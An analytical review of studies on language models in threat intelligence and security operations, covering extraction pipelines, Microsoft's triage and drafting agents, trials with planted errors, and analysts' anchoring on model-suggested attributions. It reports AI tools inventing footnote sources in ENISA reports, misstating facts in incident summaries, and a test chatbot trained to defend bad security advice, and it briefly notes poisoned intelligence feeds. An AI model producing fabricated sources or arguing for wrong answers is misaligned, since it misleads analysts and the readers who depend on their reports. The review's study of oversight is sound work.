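In *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes a workflow that turns written threat reports into structured data. First, software removes the menus and scripts from a report's web page and passes the plain text to a language model. The software also removes images, so the model never receives command lines that appear only in screenshots, as they often do in threat reports.

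Three extractors, each a language model with its own instructions, then read the text. One collects domains and network addresses, and another collects file hashes. Together they record 12 kinds of detail about these indicators, such as whether a server belonged to the attackers or to someone they had hacked. Defenders can block an attacker's whole domain, but with a hacked website they may want to block only the malicious page. The third extractor puts the attackers' actions in order, maps them to ATT&CK, links them to any group the report names and connects each indicator to the action that used it. SentinelOne uses the results internally, for example to search for related attacks.

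The model must grade explicit statements as high evidence, strongly implied information as medium and weak hints as low, and ignore the weak hints. If nothing qualifies, it enters "None", so that whoever uses the data can leave the item out or ask an analyst.

These grades measure how clearly a report states something, not how confident its authors were. ESET explicitly attributed the Polish wiper to Sandworm, so the attribution would count as high-grade evidence, even though ESET had only medium confidence in it. The details SentinelOne lists for a threat actor are name, aliases, country and motivation, so ESET's doubt could be lost.

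None of the workflow's three phases includes human review. In its evaluation, SentinelOne ran automatic checks, such as whether a sequence of actions was free of loops and whether each ATT&CK number existed. These checks catch malformed answers, but an answer listing a real technique that the attackers never used would pass.

Analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report to extract the indicators and their details, while the models took about 3.3 minutes, making them roughly 12 times faster. SentinelOne's own figure of more than 18 times is probably an average of the individual models' speed-ups. These times exclude any checking of the models' output. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to check it, the time saved would fall from 92% to 43%.

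SentinelOne calls the study preliminary and acknowledges its difficulties, which makes the account more credible than most vendor material. A model can give different answers when it reads the same ambiguous passage twice. Expert annotators also disagreed about such passages, so the team sometimes accepted more than one answer as correct. The test covered 343 indicators and shows that the approach is feasible, but not how it performs in daily use.

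### Drafting reports at Microsoft

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analysts already use in their daily work. The paper doesn't name the analysts' company, but most of its authors work at Microsoft.

The team's work starts when a crawler collects articles about threats. In triage, analysts reject articles with too little usable information and give the rest a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. For example, a phishing campaign against a whole industry gets a 1, and new malware that affects one company gets a 3. In the next stage, deep search, analysts look for further evidence on the web, in commercial feeds and in the company's own databases. They add what they find to a draft, along with indicators, ATT&CK techniques, a timeline and advice, until more searching adds nothing useful. The draft then becomes a report for customers. Analysts on the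 team said one incident typically takes several hours.

The Threat Research Agent now does much of the searching and writes the first draft. It receives one article, writes search queries, retrieves pages, filters out the irrelevant ones and produces a draft with citations. A checking component then compares the technical details with outside sources such as VirusTotal. Experts review and correct the draft and suggest further research.

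The team uses the experts' feedback to revise the model's instructions and keeps their judgements as labelled examples for improving the models. Some of the feedback asks for more detail. One model described WIRTE, a hacking group, in a single line as linked to Hamas, while the experts wanted its history, usual victims and methods. The request is reasonable, but the added detail gives reviewers more claims to check. If a reviewer approves a draft that includes a wrong technique, the team could store the mistake as an example of good work.

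The agent can also catch details that experts miss. One expert had read several articles about an attack on MikroTik routers without noticing that many of the devices shipped with a built-in administrator account and a blank password. The agent included that fact in its draft. Chen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the agent's value, so it doesn't show how often the agent catches such details.

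Database checks catch some errors better than others. One model mistook a commit ID, which identifies a version of source code, for the hash of a malicious file. VirusTotal would probably have no record of that string, but it might have no record of new malware either. Checking ATT&CK can reveal a misnamed technique, but in tests with four older models, at best 42% of the techniques listed were right, even with the agent's checks. Newer models probably do better, but an expert still has to compare each technique with the evidence.

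Triage also leaves analysts with many articles to read. The published rates imply that analysts accepted 99 of 488 test articles. GPT-4o, used without the agent, found 98 of these but also let through about 175 that the analysts had rejected.

Chen and colleagues overstate some of the agent's results. They write that it improved the precision of indicator extraction by 26 percentage points, but their results table shows gains of only 2 to 5 points. They also say that experts regard its drafts as "publish-ready", but the quality scores came from GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated against experts on about 100 articles. GPT-4o gave the agent's profiles of threat actors their lowest scores for crediting sources, at no more than 3.4 out of 5.

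In an older account, from 2024, Microsoft described how its Defender Experts, who investigate incidents for customers and whose work is closer to that of a SOC, used Security Copilot to explain suspicious scripts, look up threat intelligence and write incident summaries. Microsoft said that analysts wrote the summaries 90% faster, but not how long they had taken before or how many incidents the figure covered. The written account mentions no mistakes and no review step, although the summaries go to customers. It is useful mainly for showing which tasks Microsoft chose to advertise.

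### Invented sources in ENISA's reports

ENISA (2025) published its method for producing threat reports in August 2025. Analysts collect information every day and grade each source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. They then sort, analyse and write up their findings. The draft goes through an internal review, an expert group, management approval and proofreading before final edits and publication.

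Two months later, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*. They thanked national liaison officers, incident response teams and members of ENISA's partnership programme for feedback and validation, so the report probably had more reviewers than many commercial reports.

Some sources cited in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, didn't exist. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of this report and another from November because some passages seemed inconclusive and links didn't work. In one of the two, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. One link that supposedly led to a Microsoft page had "APT29" in its address, but Microsoft calls that Russian group Midnight Blizzard. ENISA took responsibility, blamed human error and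 said that AI had been allowed to make "minor editorial revisions".

That explanation leaves out when the AI made its changes. If it made them during the final edits, the reviewers may never have seen the invented links. If it made them earlier, the reviewers evidently read the text without opening all the sources. Outside experts may have concentrated on whether the report described their own sector accurately and assumed that ENISA had checked the footnotes. Grading the sources at the start wouldn't have helped, because a model can replace a good link with a false one afterwards. A reviewer who opened just 50 of the 492 footnotes at random would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 26.

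The footnotes matter in this report because ENISA relies solely on attributions by national authorities and private companies to link attacks to countries. A reader who follows a link to an invented source can't find out who made the attribution, on what evidence or with how much confidence. An invented source doesn't make the attribution wrong, and APT29 and Midnight Blizzard are the same group.

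ENISA corrected the October report. The change log has the entry "References edited" for both December 2025 and January 2026, with no details of which references changed or why. Someone who read only the corrected version could not tell from the log that AI had been involved.

The next edition is more explicit. ENISA (2026) states that AI gave limited help with collecting and processing data, that experts validated all outputs, that the report contains no AI-generated content and that every reference was accessible at publication. The statement about references rules out dead links, but a real source could still be cited for a claim it doesn't support. Outsiders would also find mistakes in data processing harder to detect than broken links. If a model assigned a group of incidents to the wrong industry, for example, the report's percentages would change. The report's accuracy therefore depends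 heavily on how the experts validated the data, which the disclaimer doesn't explain.

### False stories in the source material

Errors can also enter a workflow before an analyst or a model starts work. ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated False Breaches Trigger Crisis Responses* summarises reporting by the news site CyberScoop on false stories about data breaches. One story described a fictitious breach, another presented an old incident as new after a website redesign, and a third contained AI-generated quotes from a security researcher who had never spoken to the publication. Companies had to respond to the stories as they would to a real crisis.

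A workflow like Microsoft's starts with articles a crawler has collected, so it could pick up such a story. The story might pass triage because it contains specific technical details. A deep search might then find other sites repeating it, which would seem to confirm it. Checking indicators against VirusTotal would not help if the story listed none.

Attackers can also plant false reports. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025), a study of such attacks, notes that confirmed cases of attackers poisoning threat intelligence platforms rarely become public.

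### Why few errors become public

Well-documented cases like ENISA's seem to be rare, and the closest parallels come from outside threat intelligence teams. ThreatCluster's *EY Withdraws Report Due to AI Hallucinations in Cybersecurity Claims* (2026) reports that the consulting firm EY retracted a study of loyalty programmes after researchers found that 60% of its references were invented or misattributed.

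Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* covers a withdrawn paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, which attributed about 81% of ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to groups using AI. A critic who monitors many of those groups said the claim was untrue and the paper gave no evidence for it. Nothing in that account suggests that a language model produced the claim, and people made unsupported claims about attackers long before they had assistants.

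ENISA's errors came to light partly because anyone can read its reports for free and click the links. Much threat intelligence goes only to paying customers or trusted partners, who may have agreed not to share it. It is also much harder to prove that a report names the wrong group than to show that a web page is missing. If an assistant had suggested on poor evidence that Sandworm or Static Tundra carried out the Polish attack, a reader could easily have taken the result for an ordinary disagreement between experts.

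A team that finds its own mistake has reasons to correct it quietly, since customers pay for accuracy. A company that also sells the assistant has even more reason to do so. The team may not know that a model caused the mistake if several people edited the draft and nobody recorded which sentences came from the assistant. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare. Invented references probably make up a larger share of the known cases than of all model errors, because they are the easiest to prove.

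## Controlled experiments with security analysts

Outsiders may never find out when a threat intelligence team publishes a mistake, but in an experiment, researchers can plant a mistake and count how many analysts catch it. Most experiments with security analysts don't do this. They compare the speed and accuracy of people with and without an assistant, which shows whether the assistant helps on average but not what analysts do when it is wrong. The main exception is a Microsoft trial of an agent that sorts suspicious emails.

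### Trials without planted errors

Microsoft ran its first randomised trials of Security Copilot between October 2023 and January 2024. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 security novices and then 147 professionals. Half of each group used Defender with the assistant and half used Defender alone. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other fraud from a hijacked inbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of what had happened.

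| | Novices alone | Novices with assistant | Professionals alone | Professionals with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score (out of 15) | 7.2 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 5.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

Novices gained far more from the assistant than professionals did, and with it they answered the questions as well as professionals did. At equal accuracy, the assistant made novices about 26% faster and professionals about 23% faster.

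The summary scores are hard to interpret. Participants could paste in the assistant's own summary, so a novice who did that without reading it could get a high score. The language model that graded the summaries counted expected facts, but the researchers didn't ask it to look for unsupported claims. A summary with all the expected facts and an invented attacker would have received full marks for content. The researchers don't describe giving participants deliberately wrong output, so the trials can't show how often participants would have caught such errors.

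Novices who used the assistant thought it had saved them 38 minutes. The control group took only five minutes longer, partly because many of its members gave up. Edelman (2024) commented on a slide about this result in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, "They appreciate the help!" The gap between these figures is also a reason to be careful with the time savings that analysts report in surveys and interviews.

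Professionals were 26% slower with the assistant on the questions about how to respond. This was the shortest task, and the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a summary for customers, lists the speed gains on the other three tasks but omits this one. The review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* points out that the vendor was evaluating its own product and that no independent researchers had replicated the novice trial.

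Microsoft later repeated the method with 181 IT administrators. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found a 35% gain in accuracy. They let participants use any other tool, and a quarter of the control group said they had used some kind of AI, mostly ChatGPT. Future trials will probably also struggle to find a comparison group that works without AI.

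A newer trial tested Dropzone AI, an agent that investigates alerts. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate two alerts with or without the agent. Those with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The association also announced that they were 22% and 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. These differences are much smaller, so the two accounts probably use different scores. If the groups were about equal in size, the four-point gap on the second alert could easily be due to chance.

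Both groups were equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, but this doesn't rule out over-reliance as the source of the gains, as Virtualization Review infers it does. People who accept a wrong answer from an agent can be as confident as people who work out a right one. Neither account mentions any planted errors. Dropzone supported the project, although the association says the company had no influence on the content.

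### The phishing triage trial

Employees at large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and most are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent reads these reports and marks each email as malicious or not. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft's James Bono tested how the agent affects the analysts who check reported emails.

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. Bono needed errors to test the analysts, so he created 15. In ten, the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, and in five it wrongly flagged a harmless one. To create each wrongly cleared email, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a justification written for a similar harmless email. For example,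 an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the justification for a genuine message from Microsoft 365.

The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, about a third of them with more than three years' experience. Bono had already excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. He divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- **Control (52 analysts):** emails in random order, with no mention of AI
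- **Aware (56):** emails the agent had flagged came first, and analysts saw its verdict and a short justification
- **Blind (59):** the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI

Each analyst sorted 25 emails. The agent had correctly flagged four, correctly cleared 19, wrongly flagged one and wrongly cleared one. Bono told the Aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct, which was true of the emails they saw.

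Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. Bono ranked them on accuracy and on speed, then multiplied the two rankings. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who made an honest effort $35.

The results below compare the Aware and Control groups.

| What the agent did | What analysts did | Aware | Control | p-value |
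|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a malicious email | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Wrongly cleared a malicious email | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The most worrying result is in the last row. Unaided analysts missed 17% of these malicious emails, while analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict missed 46%, so the effect of the advice is 29 percentage points. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these figures are based on about 26 misses in the Aware group and nine in the Control group. The true effect could plausibly be from about 12 to 46 points, but is very unlikely to be zero.

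In the second row, unaided analysts wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, and the agent's verdicts cut this to 14%. In an average queue of 25 emails, an aided analyst raised about four fewer false alarms on emails the agent had correctly cleared, but missed about 0.3 more malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a successful phishing email costs the company.

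Some of the 29-point difference may come from the order of the emails rather than the verdict. Aware analysts always saw the wrongly cleared email after the fifth position, when they may have been tired or expecting harmless emails, while the Control group could see it at any position. Bono doesn't report the miss rate for the Blind group, which would separate the two effects because that group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts.

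### Did analysts rubber-stamp the agent?

Bono writes that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". He cites as evidence that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group did and was not significantly more likely to accept a wrong "malicious" verdict.

The extra time is fairly good evidence that analysts looked at what the agent had flagged. The second point is weaker because, with groups this small, the six-point difference is compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 25. The trial didn't detect rubber-stamping of these verdicts, but it could have missed much of it.

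The claim also covers only the "malicious" verdicts. When the agent cleared an email, analysts were much more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Bono reports this in the results and says that analysts were less diligent about these emails, but the abstract includes only the more reassuring result for malicious verdicts, so a security manager who read only the abstract would get the wrong impression.

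The trial's rules also gave analysts who wanted the $85 good reason to follow the agent. An analyst who copied all its verdicts without opening any emails would have scored 35 points out of 40. Based on the rates in the table, the average unaided analyst scored about 29 and the average aided analyst about 33. Copying would also have been by far the fastest method.

That makes it harder to say how much of the effect was automation bias. Some of these analysts may have decided that an email with a 95% chance of being harmless wasn't worth two minutes, though the malicious email gets through whichever explanation is right. Real SOCs also reward speed, although an analyst there may have to explain a missed attack to a manager.

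### Should anyone review the emails an agent clears?

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges harmless, and analysts review only those it flags. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and argues that the trial supports it. Analysts tend to agree with the agent when it judges an email harmless, so having them review those emails too takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

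Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, roughly the rate in Bono's sample. If the agent finds 80% of the malicious ones, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples, it flags about 94 and wrongly clears about 24. The trial's rates give the number that analysts would catch.

| Malicious emails caught | Unaided, reviewing everything | Aided, reviewing everything | Aided, reviewing flagged emails only |
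|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 94 the agent flagged | 77 | 83 | 83 |
| Of the 24 the agent wrongly cleared | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Total caught | 97 | 96 | 83 |
| Total missed | 21 | 22 | 35 |

If analysts review every email, the agent barely changes how many they miss, but it does change which ones. Unaided analysts miss 21 emails, including only four that the agent would have cleared. Aided analysts miss 22, including 11 that the agent cleared.

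This concentration makes a second opinion less useful. If two unaided analysts separately looked at one of these emails, both would miss it about 3% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. If both had seen the agent's wrong verdict, they would both miss it 21% of the time. An attacker who found a style of email that the agent reliably cleared could also keep using that style.

The last column shows what happens when nobody reviews the cleared emails. The team misses the 13 malicious emails that aided analysts would have caught, or 11% of all the malicious emails. Bono calls the protection from reviewing these emails "minimal", which seems to understate it. He finds no statistically significant fall in the share of malicious emails caught, which averages 79% for the Control group and 70% under the protocol, and the estimated gap narrows to four points after he adjusts for experience.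 But a difference that isn't significant in a trial of this size could still matter to a company that receives thousands of reports.

His argument about time is better. Analysts in the Aware group spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper's table gives the times in seconds, but the figures only add up to its totals if they are minutes.) Reviewing the roughly 882 cleared emails would take about 26 hours and catch 13 malicious ones, or about two hours per catch. A small company might reasonably decide to spend those hours on something else, though a defence contractor might not.

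The paper's headline figures are also for an agent that makes no mistakes, as was the case on the original 93. With such an agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The figure drops to 5.0 if 80% of the emails the agent flags are malicious and it finds 80% of the malicious ones. In both cases, most of the gain comes from leaving out the cleared emails. The Aware group took about 50 minutes to get through the full queue of 25 and the Control group took about 57, a difference that could be due to chance.

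### How realistic were the errors?

The agent's real mistakes probably differ from the errors Bono planted, which were on emails that the agent had judged correctly. Those emails may be easier than the ones it misjudges. If the agent's real errors occur on emails that also confuse people, unaided analysts would miss more than 17% of them, and the agent's advice would add less harm than the trial suggests.

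The justifications could bias the result the other way. Bono took them from other emails and kept them generic so that they wouldn't obviously contradict the email the analyst was reviewing. An agent that had really misjudged an email could give specific reasons, such as a legitimate-looking sender address, and those might be more persuasive. The justification was also in a separate text file that analysts had to open, whereas the verdict was on the main screen. Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened the file.

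All the analysts were new to the agent, and Bono told them how accurate it was. In daily use, analysts form their own impression of its accuracy over months. If they see it clear 19 emails out of 20 correctly, they may check its work less carefully, which could push the miss rate above 46%. Analysts who had once let a serious attack through might have a lower miss rate.

Bono works for Microsoft, and his conclusion supports the way the product already worked, which is a reason to read his interpretation sceptically. But he also published the figure least favourable to the product and enough detail for others to dispute his interpretation, and few vendor studies in this field do either.

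### Correcting a model's incident summaries

Unlike a verdict on an email, a written summary can be wrong in just one clause. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. The researchers planted no errors because the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, already made enough. The model was already old when the study came out.

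First, 15 analysts read incident records and compared the original summaries, which colleagues had written in 2022 or 2023, with summaries by the model. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They pointed out factual errors by the model in 42% of the comparisons and missing details in 35%. One of its summaries implied that malware had been stopped before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. If that mistake reached a published threat report, other teams could search for a malware family that didn't exist.

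The instructions probably caused some of the omissions. The researchers had told the model to write two or three sentences and to avoid technical words and code, and analysts then complained that technical details were missing.

Next, 15 analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and edited 75 drafts by the model. They reported correcting facts in 44 of the drafts (59%), and the median edit changed 27% of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Afterwards, seven of 13 analysts said they preferred to start from a draft and five preferred to write without one. Those who disliked the drafts mainly objected to having to check the facts.

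Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). Kramer and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models do better together. But the comparison favors the model, because the original writers were finishing real investigations, perhaps in a hurry, while the participants had only one task and a list of what a good summary contains. The 67 summaries that participants wrote from scratch would have been a fairer comparison.

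The study also doesn't measure how many errors survived the editing. The two judges chose the better summary, which could still contain a false statement. In the first part of the study, about four analysts on average saw each of the model's summaries, so the researchers could have counted how often one analyst noticed an error that another missed. That would give a rough idea of how reliable such checks are.

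One participant valued writing summaries because it let them confirm that the investigation had followed every lead and that the story made sense. Threat intelligence analysts do much of their thinking while they write, so a team that has a model write the first draft saves time but may lose this check. Another participant suspected that errors would be easier to spot in an incident they had investigated themselves. If so, a reviewer who first learns of a case from the model's draft is poorly placed to correct it.

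### Experiments on explanations

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an assistant's recommendation about an alert. The 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students, each judged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level, shown as a bar or shading | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
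| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence level, with reasoning available on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

An analyst might learn from the third kind that the alert would matter less if the address were not on a list of known threats. People found this kind the most tiring, but it gave them something to test. They read the written reasoning fastest, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

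The study doesn't report how many of the recommendations were wrong or how often novices followed the wrong ones. It also had no group that received recommendations without explanations. Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, uses "trust calibration" to mean a score on a scale of trust in automation. A high score means that people trusted the tool, which is good calibration only if the tool was trustworthy.

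Better tests are possible. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an experiment with a chatbot trained to give bad security advice and defend it, for example by claiming that long passwords are no longer necessary. Choosing a password is far simpler than investigating an intrusion, but a chatbot that argues for its mistakes is closer to a real assistant than a verdict with a borrowed justification. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a 40-person experiment on how to display an AI system's confidence to people sorting alerts, but leaves it to future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

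Testing in a working SOC is harder still. Banstola and colleagues ruled out controlled experiments in their university study because they wanted to disrupt the analysts as little as possible. Planting errors in live work would also risk a missed attack.

### Studies with threat intelligence tasks

*Evaluating the Usability of LLMs in Threat Intelligence Enrichment* (Srikanth, Hasanuzzaman and Meem, 2024) is the closest study to everyday threat intelligence work, but it examined usability. Ten people with cybersecurity experience received a file of data from old threat reports. Each spent about 25 minutes with each of two of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Cohere, Copilot and Meta AI), using them to sort the indicators and summarise what the attackers had done. Participants thought aloud as they worked.

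Most complaints were practical. Several chatbots couldn't open the file, and all four people who used Copilot were annoyed that it forgot earlier conversations. When the researchers tried the chatbots themselves, none could look up a file hash in VirusTotal. These findings are mostly out of date, since Google's assistant now has VirusTotal's data built in. The study didn't measure whether participants noticed wrong answers, although one task was to assess the quality of the output.

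The paper also mistakenly describes Microsoft's Copilot chatbot as a specialised language within Haskell, a programming language, for monitoring systems such as aircraft electronics. That language exists and is also called Copilot, but it is unrelated to the chatbot. Because the paper cites a real publication about the language, a reviewer who checked only that the reference was genuine would have missed the error.

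*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in the field. It found only one directly relevant test, in which expert reviewers judged fake threat intelligence to be genuine as often as real threat intelligence. The sample was only ten, and an attacker's forgery differs from an assistant's mistake. Still, the result suggests that experts can't trust a report just because it sounds right.

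### From email triage to intelligence analysis

The phishing result probably applies best to threat intelligence work that involves filtering. An analyst may ask an assistant which of 200 new reports matter to a bank, and then read only the ten it picks. The other 190 have been ruled out, like the cleared emails in the trial. Microsoft's briefing agent works in a similar way, since its readers see only the threats it selected. Aided analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails because they had to look at them, but someone who reads only the briefing can't catch a threat that was wrongly left out.

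It is harder to predict how analysts would handle an open-ended judgement. Checking an email took them a couple of minutes, with all the evidence in one folder. Checking a claim about an intrusion can take days, and the annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* found that people correct fewer errors when a correction takes more effort. Analysts in the trial also knew how accurate the agent was, but nobody has a comparable figure for an assistant's suggestions about who was behind an attack.

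On the other hand, threat intelligence analysts usually have more time than participants sorting 25 emails for a prize, and colleagues often read their work. They may also be more suspicious of a surprising claim about a state-backed group than of a "not malicious" label on a newsletter.

An experiment with more than two possible answers would make it easier to tell whether analysts had taken a wrong answer from the agent. When the only choices are "malicious" and "harmless", an unaided analyst who makes a mistake always makes the same one as the agent, which happened 17% of the time in Bono's trial. If analysts had to choose among dozens of groups, few would arrive at the same wrong name by themselves. A researcher who planted that name and saw it in many of the final reports could be fairly sure that the analysts had taken it from the agent.

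## Anchoring on an attribution suggested by a model

No published experiment seems to have given threat intelligence analysts a wrong group name from a model and measured how much it changed their attributions. The closest studies were of crowd workers, pathologists, military cadets and digital forensic examiners. Judging from their results, a suggested name would probably influence analysts, but some of that influence would be sensible.

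*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel contained no information about the answer, so it shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate. But a group name suggested by an assistant may reflect real similarities with earlier attacks, so an analyst who ignored it completely could also be making a mistake.

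### How a suggested name can shape a case

An analyst investigating the Polish attacks might paste the first log into an assistant and read that Sandworm is the likely culprit before forming a view and before most of the evidence has come in.

The name then affects what the analyst looks for. The obvious next step is to compare the new wiper with Sandworm's earlier ones. ESET did this and found real similarities. But an analyst who spends the day on Sandworm's malware isn't comparing the attackers' servers and routers with those of Static Tundra, the group that CERT Polska named. Even if every match with Sandworm is genuine, the analyst can't tell whether the resemblance is unusual without checking other groups for matches too.

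The name also affects how the analyst reads ambiguous evidence. The scripts that spread the two wipers did much the same thing, but their code was not very similar. An analyst who suspects Sandworm may conclude that the group rewrote its script, while one who suspects someone else may conclude that two groups had the same idea. Sandworm's habit of acting covertly in Poland should count against the attribution, but an anchored analyst can explain the difference away as a change of tactics.

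The analyst's draft report may include a section on Sandworm's history and likely motives. A cautious editor might change "Sandworm" to "probably Sandworm" but leave the rest, so the report still has three paragraphs on Sandworm and none on the other suspects. Once the report is public, an assistant that searches the web can find it and cite it to another analyst, who may mistake it for independent support for the attribution.

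### Why attribution is especially exposed

Analysts rarely find out whether an attribution was right, since attackers seldom confess and few cases reach a court. An analyst could accept 50 group names from an assistant over two years without learning whether 30 or 48 of them were right. Without that feedback, analysts may have to rely on whether colleagues agree, which is weak evidence if the colleagues asked the same assistant.

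Groups also share tools and servers. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a case from its attribution dataset in which an automated attribution system merged a campaign that exploited a flaw in F5 BIG-IP, a network device, with an intrusion by a different actor. The two had different payloads and hit different industries, but the system relied heavily on shared malware hashes and on how close the attackers' servers were to each other. Analysts who received only the merged result would have had to notice the differences themselves.

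Hashes and addresses are usually among the first evidence an analyst has, but they are weak evidence for attribution. An assistant asked early in a case to name the attacker has to rely on them. Stronger evidence tends to come later, when the analyst already has a name in mind.

Some attackers plant false clues about who they are. In 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a forged trace copied from the malware of Lazarus, a North Korean group, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A forgery like that could easily mislead a model that compares code. Attackers could also test their malware on a commercial assistant before an attack and adjust the false clues until the assistant named the group they wanted to blame.

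### Weight of advice

Researchers often measure the influence of advice with this ratio:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that Sandworm carried out an attack, an assistant puts it at 80%, and the analyst settles on 65%. The analyst moved 25 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the advice matches the initial estimate, the ratio is undefined.

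*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and that general practitioners gave an AI's cancer risk estimates a weight of about 0.54. It also cites 0.5, which means averaging one's own estimate with the advice, as a generally rational weight when the advice is well intentioned and independent of that estimate.

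Splitting the difference with the assistant is a poor rule for attribution, because how far the analyst should move depends on how much of the assistant's evidence is new to them. Suppose the assistant started from even odds and reached 80% using only evidence the analyst had never seen. That evidence favours Sandworm by 4 to 1, which should take the analyst from 40% to about 73%, a weight of 0.82 on the assistant's estimate. If the assistant used only evidence that the analyst had already weighed correctly, the analyst should stay at 40%, a weight of 0. The analyst who settled on 65% moved too little in the first case and too much in the second.

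The weight-of-advice ratio measures how much the advice influenced someone, which isn't quite the same as anchoring. An analyst who sticks to their own first guess is also anchored, but has a low weight of advice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst can become too confident in a suggested attribution without anchoring on it. Suppose groups A and B are the only suspects, and the analyst starts with even odds. The analyst then finds malware that is three times as likely to appear if A was responsible as if B was. The odds are now 3 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 75%.

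The analyst gives the same malware to an assistant, which names A. If the assistant used nothing else, its answer adds no evidence, and the analyst should stay at 75%. But the answer feels like a second opinion, and an analyst who treats it as further evidence favoring A by 4:1 will raise the odds from 3:1 to 12:1, or 92%.

Later, server records turn up that favour B by 6:1. The odds on A should fall from 3:1 to 3:6, which is a probability of 33%. The analyst who counted the malware twice goes from 12:1 to 12:6 and still thinks A is 67% likely.

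That analyst weighed the server records correctly but had made a mistake earlier. An anchored analyst can start from the correct 75% and still reach the same figure, because their attachment to A leads them to treat the new evidence as worth only 1.5 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

| Confidence in group A | Correct | Double counting | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the malware (3 to 1 for A) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
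| After the assistant names A | 75% | 92% | 75% |
| After the server records (6 to 1 for B) | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Both analysts would publish the wrong attribution, but they need different help. The first should find out what the assistant based its answer on. The second should judge how strong the server records are before considering what they mean for A. A team that recorded its confidence only at the end of the case couldn't tell which mistake it had made.

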